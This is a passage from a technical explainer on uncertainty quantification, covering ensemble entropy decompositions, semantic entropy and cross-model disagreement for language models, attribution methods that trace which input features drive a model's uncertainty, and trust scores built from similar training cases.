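For each model, the sum over answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the models' average. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. Total entropy is therefore the models' average entropy plus their average divergence from that average prediction. Statisticians call this average divergence mutual information. If someone picks a model at random and draws an answer from its probabilities, mutual information is the average number of bits they learn about the answer from knowing which model was picked.

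Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, one with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits for disagreement. Two models that both give (0.5, 0.5) have the same average and total entropy, but no disagreement.

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Total entropy | Average within models | Disagreement |
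|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Many models, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The usual interpretation is that the average within models is aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement is epistemic. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, gives the reasoning: fixing one model removes the doubt about which model is right, so any entropy that remains is aleatoric. On this view, more data should help in the first row of the table but not in the second. (Developers can also score each part of the input for its contribution to the disagreement, which is one form of uncertainty attribution.)

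Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. The last row of the table represents complete ignorance, since every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common among the ensemble's members. Yet the disagreement is only 0.28 bits, far less than when two models are each certain of a different answer.

The same gap between two models' probabilities also gives a higher disagreement score when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. The score is 0.03 bits when the models give "yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.11 bits when they give 0.8 and 1.0. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) therefore uses variance instead of entropy. If p is each model's probability for an answer and q is the average of p across models, the total variance q(1 − q) is the average of p(1 − p) plus the variance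 of p between models. The variance between models is 0.01 for both pairs. The paper presents this split as free of the faults of mutual information, but one seems to remain, since conflict between models still scores higher than ignorance. For a yes-or-no question, the variance between models is 0.25 when two models are certain of opposite answers and only 0.083 when many models' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

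Another problem is that the aleatoric estimate depends on how much the models have learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard collections, using deep ensembles and a second method that samples variants of one network. More data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but in three of the four combinations of method and collection, the estimate started high and fell as the data grew. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, in some tests to 3 × 3 pixels or fewer, the aleatoric estimate generally rose, as it should. But the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low, even where accuracy collapsed. The changes in total entropy made more sense than those in either part, so an ensemble seems better at showing whether a prediction is doubtful than at showing which remedy would help.

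### Sampling one language model many times

Training several large language models just to compare them is rarely affordable. But a single model can give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its tokens at random according to their probabilities. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to make models better at reasoning problems, the user asks a question several times and takes the most common final answer. If seven of ten solutions to an arithmetic problem end in 42, the user takes 42 as the answer and can use 0.7 as the confidence in it.

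How much repeated answers differ depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token and normally gives the same answer each time, so every answer looks certain. A high temperature makes answers vary even on easy questions. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of sensitivity to settings serious enough to make deployment unsafe.

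Counting identical answers works for numbers but not for sentences, because different wordings of one claim would count as different answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to solve this problem, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect confabulations, which are answers that a model makes up. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure:

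1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Compare each answer with the groups formed so far. Add it to a group if it entails an answer there and that answer entails it in return. Otherwise, start a new group.
3. Work out the probability of each group and take the entropy over the groups.

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The check runs in both directions because "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so they belong in different groups. A second language model usually does the checking. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists DeBERTa, a small model trained to compare sentences, and GPT-3.5 as options. Checking errors can raise the entropy by splitting answers with the same meaning into two groups, or lower it by merging answers with different meanings.

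For the third step, the user can add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A simpler version is to count the answers in each group, which also works when the user sees only the text and not the probabilities. If ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 3.32 bits if they had ten different meanings.

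Semantic entropy is not a confidence value. It can rank answers, which is enough for AUROC, but the Brier score and ECE require a probability. The share of answers in the largest group could serve as one, but it ignores how the remaining answers are split. Groups of 6, 3 and 1 and groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 both give 0.6, although the entropy is 1.30 bits in the first case and 1.77 bits in the second. To use the entropy itself, a developer would have to fit a conversion on answers marked as correct or incorrect, much as in Platt scaling.

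Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one answer, and comparing them takes more. Even then, an answer that the model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing, so the estimated uncertainty tends to be too low. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) starts from a prior belief about how the answers' meanings are distributed and updates it with each sample. This method needed 41% fewer samples on average to reach the same performance. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's hidden states can avoid repeated sampling.

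### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement is also hard to interpret when a question has more than one right answer. If a model is asked repeatedly for one component of the fire triangle and its answers vary between heat, fuel and oxygen, they have high semantic entropy even though all of them are correct.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) explains why entropy works well when there is only one right answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy means that the model gives one answer a high probability, and that answer is usually right if the model is accurate overall. Neither argument holds when there are several right answers. Mutual information has the same weakness. If two models each give a different answer a probability of 100%, their disagreement is at its maximum, but the average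 of their predictions is exactly right if each answer occurs half the time.

To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of 468 and 2,553 questions and estimated the probability of each right answer from how often English Wikipedia mentions the corresponding fact. They then tested how often an estimator correctly ranked two questions by the model's true epistemic uncertainty, which they defined as the divergence between these probabilities and the model's own. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across six models, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one right answer each, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on the first new set and 0.57 to 0.67 on the second. The score for mutual information between three models fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 and 0.6 on the new sets.

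These results depend on what counts as an error. A model that always answers "oxygen" has a large error by this definition because it never mentions heat or fuel, even though its answer is always right. The low scores therefore probably exaggerate the problem for a user who needs only one correct answer. They matter more when the proportions are important, for example when a doctor asks which of several diseases is most likely.

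### The same wrong answer every time

The main objection to methods based on repeated answers is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, its semantic entropy is 0 and its self-consistency is 1, just as they would be if it always gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues argue that most methods for estimating the uncertainty of language models merely cluster a model's outputs, and so measure consistency rather than correctness. A model that learned to state its consistency as its confidence would have the same problem.

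Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, respond by comparing the model with others. The MIT Jameel Clinic lists this work, led from MIT, under ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The method needs only the text of the answers. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores the similarity of two answers by comparing their lists. It then computes three quantities for the model under test, the target:

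- Uncertainty within the model is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's own answers.
- Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between the target's answers and those of every model in a group that includes the target.
- Cross-model uncertainty is the total minus the uncertainty within the model.

Suppose, for simplicity, that two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same and 0 otherwise. The target always answers "Sydney", so its uncertainty within the model is 0. Of the four other models in the group, one also answers "Sydney" and three answer "Canberra". Counting itself, the target matches two of the five models, so the average similarity is 0.4 and the total uncertainty is 0.6, all of which comes from disagreement between models.

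Hamidieh and colleagues call the uncertainty within the model aleatoric, but the label doesn't quite fit. A model that has never learned someone's birthday may guess a different date each time because of ignorance rather than noise. The total uncertainty can still be useful for ranking answers even if its parts don't match aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The main experiment used five small language models from different companies, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered 100 prompts from each of ten datasets, which covered question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. A larger model judged the answers against reference solutions. The researchers compared ten answers from the target model alone with two answers from each of the five models, so that both sets contained ten answers.

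On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the average AUROC rose from 0.58 with the target's own answers to 0.73 with the total. On CoQA, whose questions are asked in conversation, it rose from 0.66 to 0.80. But the models got only three to seven of the 100 CoQA answers wrong, so that gain depends on very few errors. With all models and datasets combined, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. The practical benefit on HotpotQA was modest. When the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, accuracy was 69.2% with the total and 66.2% with the target's own answers.

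Two other results address consistent errors more directly. Among the 5% of answers where the target was most consistent, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model uncertainty than the right ones. On TriviaQA, one answer from each of the five models gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the target, while 20 answers from the target alone gave 0.71 to 0.84. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because the paper's main results for the total on TriviaQA are lower, at 0.78 to 0.90.

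Adding other models can also make the estimate worse. Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but adding the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63, probably because weaker models disagreed with its correct answers. Summaries cause a different problem, because good summaries of the same article can differ in content. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, typically those with a single correct answer.

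Sampling answers from several models takes longer than sampling from one, mostly because more models have to be loaded. In the TriviaQA test, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds on one graphics processor, and two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds. With five processors in parallel, the five-model method took about 78 seconds.

### When models share their errors

Comparing models reveals an error only if at least one of them gives a different answer. Suppose five models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong on only 0.03% of questions and all five are right on 33%, so at most about one unanimous answer in a thousand is wrong. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from a shared source, which leads all five to the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. If their other errors are independent, all five are right on about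 50% of questions, and about one unanimous answer in six is wrong.

Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates uncertainty when the models have similar training data or similar biases in their design. But models trained on the same data don't always make the same errors. If the data don't include an obscure person's birthday, each model has to guess, and the guesses will probably differ. Shared errors are more likely when the common data contain a specific false answer, such as a popular misconception or a fact that has since changed. They are also more likely when one model was trained on another's outputs and copied its mistakes.

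TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, is a natural place to look for this effect. Adding other models raised the average AUROC there only from 0.53 to 0.56. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of acceptable answers, but shared misconceptions would also limit the gain, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Choosing models from different companies reduces the overlap. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that this worked better than the more complex approaches the group tried. One alternative in the paper, adding random noise to copies of the target, helped less overall. But companies train on much of the same public text, so their models' errors may still not be independent.

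Deep ensembles are even more prone to shared errors, because all their members learn from the same dataset. If most of the melanoma photographs in the training set contain a ruler, every network may learn to treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma, and they will then all wrongly classify a harmless mole photographed next to one as melanoma. Before relying on agreement, a user can test all the models on questions with known answers and count how often a unanimous answer is wrong. The questions should resemble the intended use, since models that rarely make the same errors on trivia may often do so on medical questions.

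## Which input features make a model unsure

An ensemble can show that a prediction is doubtful, but not which part of the input is responsible. A skin classifier may be unsure about a photograph because of a tattoo, which calls for more training data, or because of blur, which calls for another picture. Uncertainty attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the model's uncertainty.

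### Driving the prediction and driving the doubt

In the earlier bus example, rain drove the prediction and a missing traffic report drove the doubt. An ordinary feature attribution can miss the report entirely. Suppose the app's figures are as follows:

| Information the app uses | Chance of a late bus | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Rain | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Missing report | 0.50 | 1.00 |
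| Both | 0.80 | 0.72 |

SHAP scores approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute Shapley values, the developer adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. Rain raises the chance by 0.50 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.40. The missing report raises the chance by 0.10 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0. The whole change in the prediction is therefore attributed to rain, even though on a rainy day the missing report lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.80 and so makes the app less sure.

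*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one feature determines the prediction and another determines its uncertainty. X and Z are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so X gets all the credit for it, but Z determines how far off it is likely to be. About 95% of outcomes lie within 0.2 of the prediction when Z is 0.1, and within 1.8 when Z is 0.9.

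The same feature can both drive a prediction and make the model unsure of it. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that relies heavily on size to predict house prices. For an exceptionally large house, size strongly influences the predicted price but also makes the model unsure, because the training data contain few such houses. One earlier test was therefore wrong to look for the source of doubt only among features that count against the prediction.

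### The covariance of attributions

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, trace an ensemble's disagreement back to the input. Their method needs a trained ensemble, or repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout, and an attribution method that scores the features for each member separately. It measures disagreement as the variance of the members' predictions. If y(m) is the prediction of member m and ȳ is the average over all M members, the variance is

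s² = (1/M) Σ [y(m) − ȳ]²

Let R(i,m) be the score of feature i for member m, and R̄(i) its average over the members. Suppose that each member's scores add up to its prediction. The difference between a member's prediction and the average prediction is then a sum over the features:

y(m) − ȳ = Σ [R(i,m) − R̄(i)]

Squaring this sum produces a product for every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. The average of such a product over the members is the covariance of the pair:

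C(i,j) = (1/M) Σ [R(i,m) − R̄(i)] · [R(j,m) − R̄(j)]

The variance s² is therefore the sum of C(i,j) over all pairs. The output is a square table with one row and one column for each feature, and its diagonal contains the variance of each feature's score. An off-diagonal entry is positive if members that give one feature an unusually high score tend to do the same for the other, and negative if they tend to give the other an unusually low score.

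Here are two ensembles with three members and two features:

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two features for each member | (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) | (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) |
| Predictions | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Variance of the first feature's score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Variance of the second feature's score | 0 | 0.67 |
| Covariance, which counts twice | 0 | −0.67 |
| Variance of the prediction | 0.67 | 0 |

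In ensemble A, all the disagreement comes from the first feature. In ensemble B, the members disagree about both features, but a member that scores the first feature higher scores the second lower by the same amount. The covariance therefore cancels the two variances (0.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.67 = 0), and all three members predict 3.

A full table is hard to read, and for an image of 10,000 pixels it has 100 million entries. Bley and colleagues therefore consider two ways to reduce it to one score per feature. The first keeps only the diagonal. It gives each feature of ensemble B a score of 0.67, although the prediction has no uncertainty to explain. These scores reflect only the members' disagreement about the reasons for the answer, which other researchers would treat as an error bar on the explanation. They are also never negative, so they can't identify a feature that reduces the disagreement.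 The second splits each covariance equally between its two features, which is the same as adding up each row. It correctly gives both features of ensemble B a score of 0.

### Which attribution methods qualify

The derivation requires the scores to add up to the prediction, a property called conservation. Schiller and colleagues add that the attribution must be linear, meaning that the explanation of an average of two models is the average of their explanations. Subtracting the average scores from a member's scores then gives the right attribution for the difference between that member's prediction and the average prediction.

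Two common methods meet both conditions, according to Schiller and colleagues. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the input. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's predictions for those two inputs, so if the members already disagree about the baseline, the table leaves out that part of the disagreement.

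Exact Shapley values are also linear, and they sum to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. But SHAP and LIME usually estimate their scores from random samples, which adds variance. Suppose three identical models have true scores of (1, 1), but sampling gives (1.1, 0.9), (0.9, 1.1) and (1, 1). Each feature then gets a diagonal entry of 0.007 even though the models agree. In a real ensemble, this noise can hide the actual disagreement between models. The problem is easy to overlook because Bley and colleagues place no restriction on the attribution method.

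Even a qualifying method can fail when a feature has the value 0. In a linear model, a feature's score is its value times its weight, so its diagonal entry is the value squared times the variance of the weight between members. If the bus app records a missing traffic report as 0, the report receives none of the uncertainty, however much its weight varies between members. LRP has the same limitation. Bley and colleagues avoided it in a study of electricity prices by replacing every input x with the four inputs 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which are never all 0.

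In that study, Bley and colleagues also trained ten networks on data from 2019 to predict German electricity prices for the next day. The networks disagreed strongly between 9 and 11 February 2020, when a storm produced very high wind power. Around midnight, the off-diagonal entries showed strong positive covariances between high renewable production and low demand. This led the researchers to suspect that both features contributed to the uncertainty through the difference between demand and renewable production. Over the whole month, they found that uncertainty was higher when this difference was small. They suggest that prices become volatile in these conditions because producers may sell below cost when turning down a fossil plant would cost more. However, the networks may also have disagreed because the training year had few such nights.

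### An output that predicts the noise

The covariance method explains only disagreement between ensemble members, so it misses noise that all of them have learned equally well. *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2025) explains this noise instead. It takes a network that predicts a number, adds a second output that predicts the variance of the outcome, and applies an ordinary attribution method to that second output.

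The training data contain no variances to learn from, only single outcomes. The network learns the variance through its loss. For an example with outcome y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance v, the loss is, up to constants,

ln v + (y − μ)²/v

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the average squared error. For example, if the squared error (y − μ)² averages 4 for inputs of a certain kind, the average loss is 4 when the network predicts a variance of 1, about 2.39 when it predicts 4, and about 3.02 when it predicts 16. Training the mean and variance together from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the mean alone and then switch to the full loss. A developer can likewise add a variance output with random starting weights to an existing network and train it a little longer.

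To test the method, Iversen and colleagues generated data with 75 features, of which 70 influenced the mean and the other five only the noise. In the harder of two versions, the noise depended on squares and products of the five features. Applying SHAP to the variance output identified on average 70% of the five noise features for a single case. Using Integrated Gradients instead of SHAP identified 38%. A version of Watson and colleagues' method identified 49%. CLUE, the counterfactual method described below, identified 7%, about what choosing five of the 75 features at random would achieve. These figures probably favour the variance output somewhat, because the researchers generated the noise from a normal distribution, and the loss used to train that output is based on the same distribution.

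A different attribution method worked best for images. Each image contained two handwritten digits, a white one that set the mean of the outcome and a grey one that set its standard deviation. LRP correctly assigned the most relevance to the grey digit, but Integrated Gradients gave the two digits similar amounts when explaining the same kind of output. A method that works on tables of numbers therefore may not work on images.

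The variance output describes aleatoric uncertainty, so it may be small even for an unfamiliar input. However, the squared error includes mistakes in the predicted mean as well as noise, so a feature can get a high score because the network hasn't learned its effect properly. Lack of data is another problem. Iversen and colleagues added noise to the three highest-scoring features in a real dataset of 1,599 red wines. This hardly affected how well the predicted variance tracked the errors, whichever method had chosen the features.

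### Shapley values of entropy

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley calculation but change the quantity that it divides among the features. An ordinary Shapley explanation of a case x uses the average prediction when only a set S of its features is known. In one of their versions, the value function is the entropy of the outcome Y given those features:

v(S) = H(Y | x(S))

The Shapley value of feature j is then a weighted average, over every set S that doesn't contain j, of the change in entropy that j brings:

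φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here d is the total number of features and |S| is the number in the set S. The weights give the same result as averaging over every order in which the features could be added.

In the bus table, rain changes the entropy by 0.47 − 0.97 = −0.50 bits if it comes first and by 0.72 − 1.00 = −0.28 bits if it comes second, an average of −0.39. The missing report changes it by 0.03 and 0.25 bits, an average of 0.14. These averages add up to −0.25 bits, the difference between the entropy with both features and with neither. So rain reduces the model's uncertainty and the missing report increases it, even though the missing report's contribution was zero in the explanation of the prediction.

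Another version first computes the entropy for each complete input and then averages these entropies over the unknown features. Suppose the bus is late exactly when a bridge is closed, which happens on half of all days. Knowing the state of the bridge lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0, so the first version gives the bridge −1 bit. But the entropy is 0 for every complete input, so the second version gives the bridge 0. The first version measures how much a feature helps to settle the outcome, and the second measures how much it makes this case more or less uncertain than the average case. In Watson and colleagues' example with X and Z, the second version gives Z all the credit, because only Z affects the spread.

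Either version requires a trained model, an uncertainty estimate for its predictions and a sample of other inputs to fill in unknown features. With an ensemble, a developer can explain the total entropy, the average entropy of the individual models or the disagreement between them. These explanations don't require the correct answers for new cases, which is useful when the answers arrive late. For example, an online advertiser may have to wait a week to learn whether a viewer bought something, but can see immediately which features made the model less sure.

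The main practical difficulty is the number of feature sets. Eleven features form 2,048 sets and 20 form more than a million, so exact calculation is practical only for small tables or special kinds of model. Training a separate uncertainty estimator for every set would take even more computation, and Watson and colleagues use only one. The result also depends on the model's own probabilities, so when the model is confidently wrong, there is almost no uncertainty to attribute to the features.

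### The nearest input the model is sure about

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) explains a model's uncertainty with a counterfactual, meaning a changed version of the input, instead of a list of scores. Its method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), looks for a similar input on which the model would be more certain and shows how the two differ. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the result might be the same digit with a clearly open top, which suggests that the half-closed top caused the uncertainty.

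Changing the pixels directly to reduce the uncertainty would be simpler, but it tends to produce scattered specks that make the network certain without making the digit any clearer. CLUE avoids this with a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two parts that learns from the same kind of data. An encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder turns such a list back into an input. Because the decoder has learned to produce plausible digits, searching through its lists is safer than searching through all possible arrangements of pixels. The method looks for the z that minimizes

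L(z) = H(y | x(z)) + d(x(z), x₀)

Here x(z) is the decoded input, x₀ is the original, H is the uncertainty of the prediction y, and d is a penalty for moving away from the original. The search works as follows:

1. Encode the original input to get a starting z.
2. Decode z and run the result through the model to get its uncertainty.
3. Add the distance penalty and work out which small change to z would reduce the total.
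4. Make the change and repeat until the total stops falling, after at most 35 rounds.

The explanation is the difference between the original input and the final one. In their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the features, which favours changing a few features over changing all of them slightly. For tabular data, they highlighted a continuous feature only if it changed by at least 15 percentiles of the training data.

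The objective can also include a penalty for changing the prediction, but the main experiments left it out, so the nearest input the model is certain about may belong to another class. An ambiguous photograph of a mole could turn into either a clear mole or a clear melanoma, and the two would highlight different parts of the skin. There can be many other solutions, and Antorán and colleagues suggest repeating the search from slightly different starting points to find several. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) presents three extensions. The first searches only within a fixed distance of the original, the second looks directly for solutions that differ from each other, and the third speeds up the method by replacing the separate search for each case with a learned mapping.

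The generative model can introduce errors of its own. If its training data contained very few tattoos, its decoder may be unable to draw one. The tattoo will then disappear from the decoded picture, and the explanation will attribute the classifier's uncertainty to it even if it had no effect. Training the generative model is also extra work, and the search needs an uncertainty measure with a usable gradient, so the method can't explain a classifier that a developer can access only through a web service.

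CLUE did poorly in Iversen and colleagues' test partly because it was designed for a different purpose, explaining why a model is unsure. On the 200 test cases with the highest uncertainty, its average scores ranked nearly all the noise features at the top. It did much worse on randomly chosen cases and on those with low uncertainty. If the model is already certain about an input, CLUE's search has little uncertainty to reduce, so it isn't suited to explaining why a model is sure.

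### Removing features and watching the uncertainty

Most of the time nobody knows the true cause of a model's doubt, so researchers need an indirect way to test these explanations. The most common is feature flipping, which removes the supposed causes and checks whether the uncertainty falls:

1. Rank the features by their uncertainty scores.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as one drawn from similar training cases, and measure the model's uncertainty again.
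3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the uncertainty against the number of replaced features and compute the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because it means that the uncertainty fell early.

Bley and colleagues ran this test on seven datasets with ensembles of ten networks. The covariance method that used LRP and kept only the diagonal had the smallest average area, 0.269. Splitting the covariances between the features gave 0.284, and applying LRP directly to the ensemble's variance gave 0.288. An older method, which scores each feature by how much a tiny change to it would alter the uncertainty, did far worse at 0.482. The four methods ranked in the same order with Monte Carlo dropout.

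The diagonal did best in this test even though it gives the wrong answer for ensemble B. Bley and colleagues suggest that this is because covariances are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as the test moves the input away from the original. The choice of cases may also have favored the diagonal. They tested the 100 cases with the highest uncertainty in each dataset, which excluded cases like ensemble B, where the disagreements cancel and the total is low. The result is therefore not a reason to ignore the covariances when two features are likely to offset each other.

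Schiller and colleagues also point out a more basic weakness of feature flipping. Replacing a feature can create an input unlike anything in the training data, which may itself make the model less certain, so a correct explanation can get a bad score.

### Tests in which the cause is known

Researchers can avoid this problem by causing the uncertainty themselves. Bley and colleagues trained five networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, after removing every picture with eyeglasses from the training data. On new photographs with eyeglasses, the covariance method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. When the researchers trained the networks further on the removed pictures, the share of uncertainty attributed to the glasses fell, and accuracy rose from 97.9% to 98.2%. An experiment with hats had a similar result. A developer would use the method in a similar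 way, to decide what data to collect. However, Bley and colleagues examined the 100 photographs whose uncertainty had fallen most after the extra training, so the experiment doesn't show how clear the explanation would be for a typical photograph.

Antorán and colleagues instead generate the whole dataset artificially. They train a second generative model on real data, treat it as the true source, and train the classifier on cases it produces. Because they know the source, they can calculate how ambiguous any input is. If CLUE's changed input only exploits a quirk of the classifier, its true ambiguity stays the same, which is how they detect the failure.

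Schiller and colleagues use "conveyance" for the general requirement that a feature's uncertainty score should rise when the feature becomes more uncertain. They test it by setting one feature at a time to an extreme value, four standard deviations above its average. If the feature's rank goes from r to r′, where 1 is the highest rank, the test score is (r − r′)/r. Moving from eighth place to second scores 0.75. Their second measure of conveyance compares the attributions with a mathematical approximation of how dropout should make them vary.

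### Eight measures that disagree

Schiller and colleagues combined the covariance method with several attribution methods and evaluated the diagonal with eight measures. They used Wine Quality, which has 11 measurements for each wine, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The ensembles came from Monte Carlo dropout and from dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of internal values. On Wine Quality, LRP and the two methods based on gradients did much better on consistency and conveyance than LIME and SHAP:

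| Wine Quality, with dropout | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking when repeated (1 is best) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Rise in rank of the changed feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Evenness of scores (lower is more selective) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Area in feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |

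The first row compares how repeated runs on the same wine ranked the features. SHAP's rankings had almost nothing in common from one run to the next. This may be because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost equally over all 11 features. Its value in the third row is close to 2.398, the value for perfectly even scores. This would happen if random sampling added about the same variance to every feature and hid the differences between them.

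A method that always moved the changed feature to first place would have an average conveyance score of about 0.73 over 11 features. Random rankings would average −0.65, and always moving the feature to last place would give −2.02. By comparison, LRP and the gradient methods were almost perfect, SHAP was close to random, and LIME ranked the changed feature last nearly every time, which sampling noise alone can't explain. But the high scores may come partly from how the methods are calculated. Input × Gradient multiplies the model's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value. In a linear model with standardized inputs, moving a feature from one standard deviation above average to four makes its diagonal entry 16 times larger, regardless of the other features' values.

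SHAP did only slightly worse than LRP on feature flipping, although its rankings were close to random. Its area was about 9% larger with dropout and 5% larger with dropconnect. This weakens the evidence from feature flipping in general, including the covariance method's modest lead in Bley and colleagues' experiments. SHAP even had the best result for stability, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, perhaps because it gave features nearly equal scores, which have little room to change.

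The comparison with LIME and SHAP uses only Wine Quality, because running them on MNIST would have taken too much computation, though a faster variant of SHAP that uses gradients was included. When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches in MNIST images, every method had a negative score for the rise in rank, from −0.14 to −0.44. They couldn't tell whether the problem lay in the attributions or in the measure.

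The measures also gave little consistent guidance about individual cases. Schiller and colleagues used a correlation to check whether the attribution methods did well and badly on the same inputs, with 1 meaning that they ranked the inputs identically. For most measures it was below 0.5. For feature flipping it was 0.82 on Wine Quality but 0.04 on MNIST. The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated. A developer choosing a method would do better to start with repeatability, which is easy to check and doesn't depend on a replacement value, and then create a known source of doubt in their own data, as in the eyeglasses experiment.

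None of the eight measures involves a person. This is typical, according to Löfström and colleagues, who surveyed 46 peer-reviewed papers on uncertainty and explanation published up to April 2025. Most of the papers overlooked how people perceive and use the explanations. The few that considered users came mainly from healthcare and human–computer interaction, and they often relied on experts to say whether an explanation agreed with what they already knew. Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE more directly by showing people its explanations and asking them to predict which new inputs would leave the model uncertain. They report that the explanations enabled people to do this.

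## Confidence estimated from explanations and from similar training cases

Uncertainty attribution explains an existing uncertainty estimate, while other methods derive the estimate from an explanation. The simplest explanation to use is a set of similar training cases. If a skin classifier labels a photograph "mole", a doctor can look up the training photographs that most resemble it. The label has better support if nearly all of them show moles than if half show melanomas.

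### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turn this comparison into a number, the trust score. It requires the classifier's answer and a set of labelled examples, usually the training data, but not the classifier's probabilities:

1. In each class, discard a small share of the examples, those farthest from their neighbours, because they may be outliers.
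2. Measure the distance from the new case to the nearest remaining example of each class.
3. Divide the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one by the distance to the predicted class.

Trust score = d(nearest other class) / d(predicted class)

Suppose the nearest mole is at distance 2, the nearest melanoma at 3 and the nearest wart at 5. If the classifier predicts "mole", the trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. If it predicts "melanoma", the score is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

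The trust score can exceed 1, so it can rank predictions but is not a confidence value. Because it is a ratio, it does not show how unfamiliar a case is. Distances of 200 and 300 also give a score of 1.5, even though nothing in the training data resembles the photograph.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under certain assumptions about its shape, a prediction with a high trust score probably matches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label for an input. But even that classifier can be wrong. If 60% of the lesions with a certain appearance are moles and 40% are melanomas, it labels them all "mole" and is wrong 40% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the score predicts errors, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

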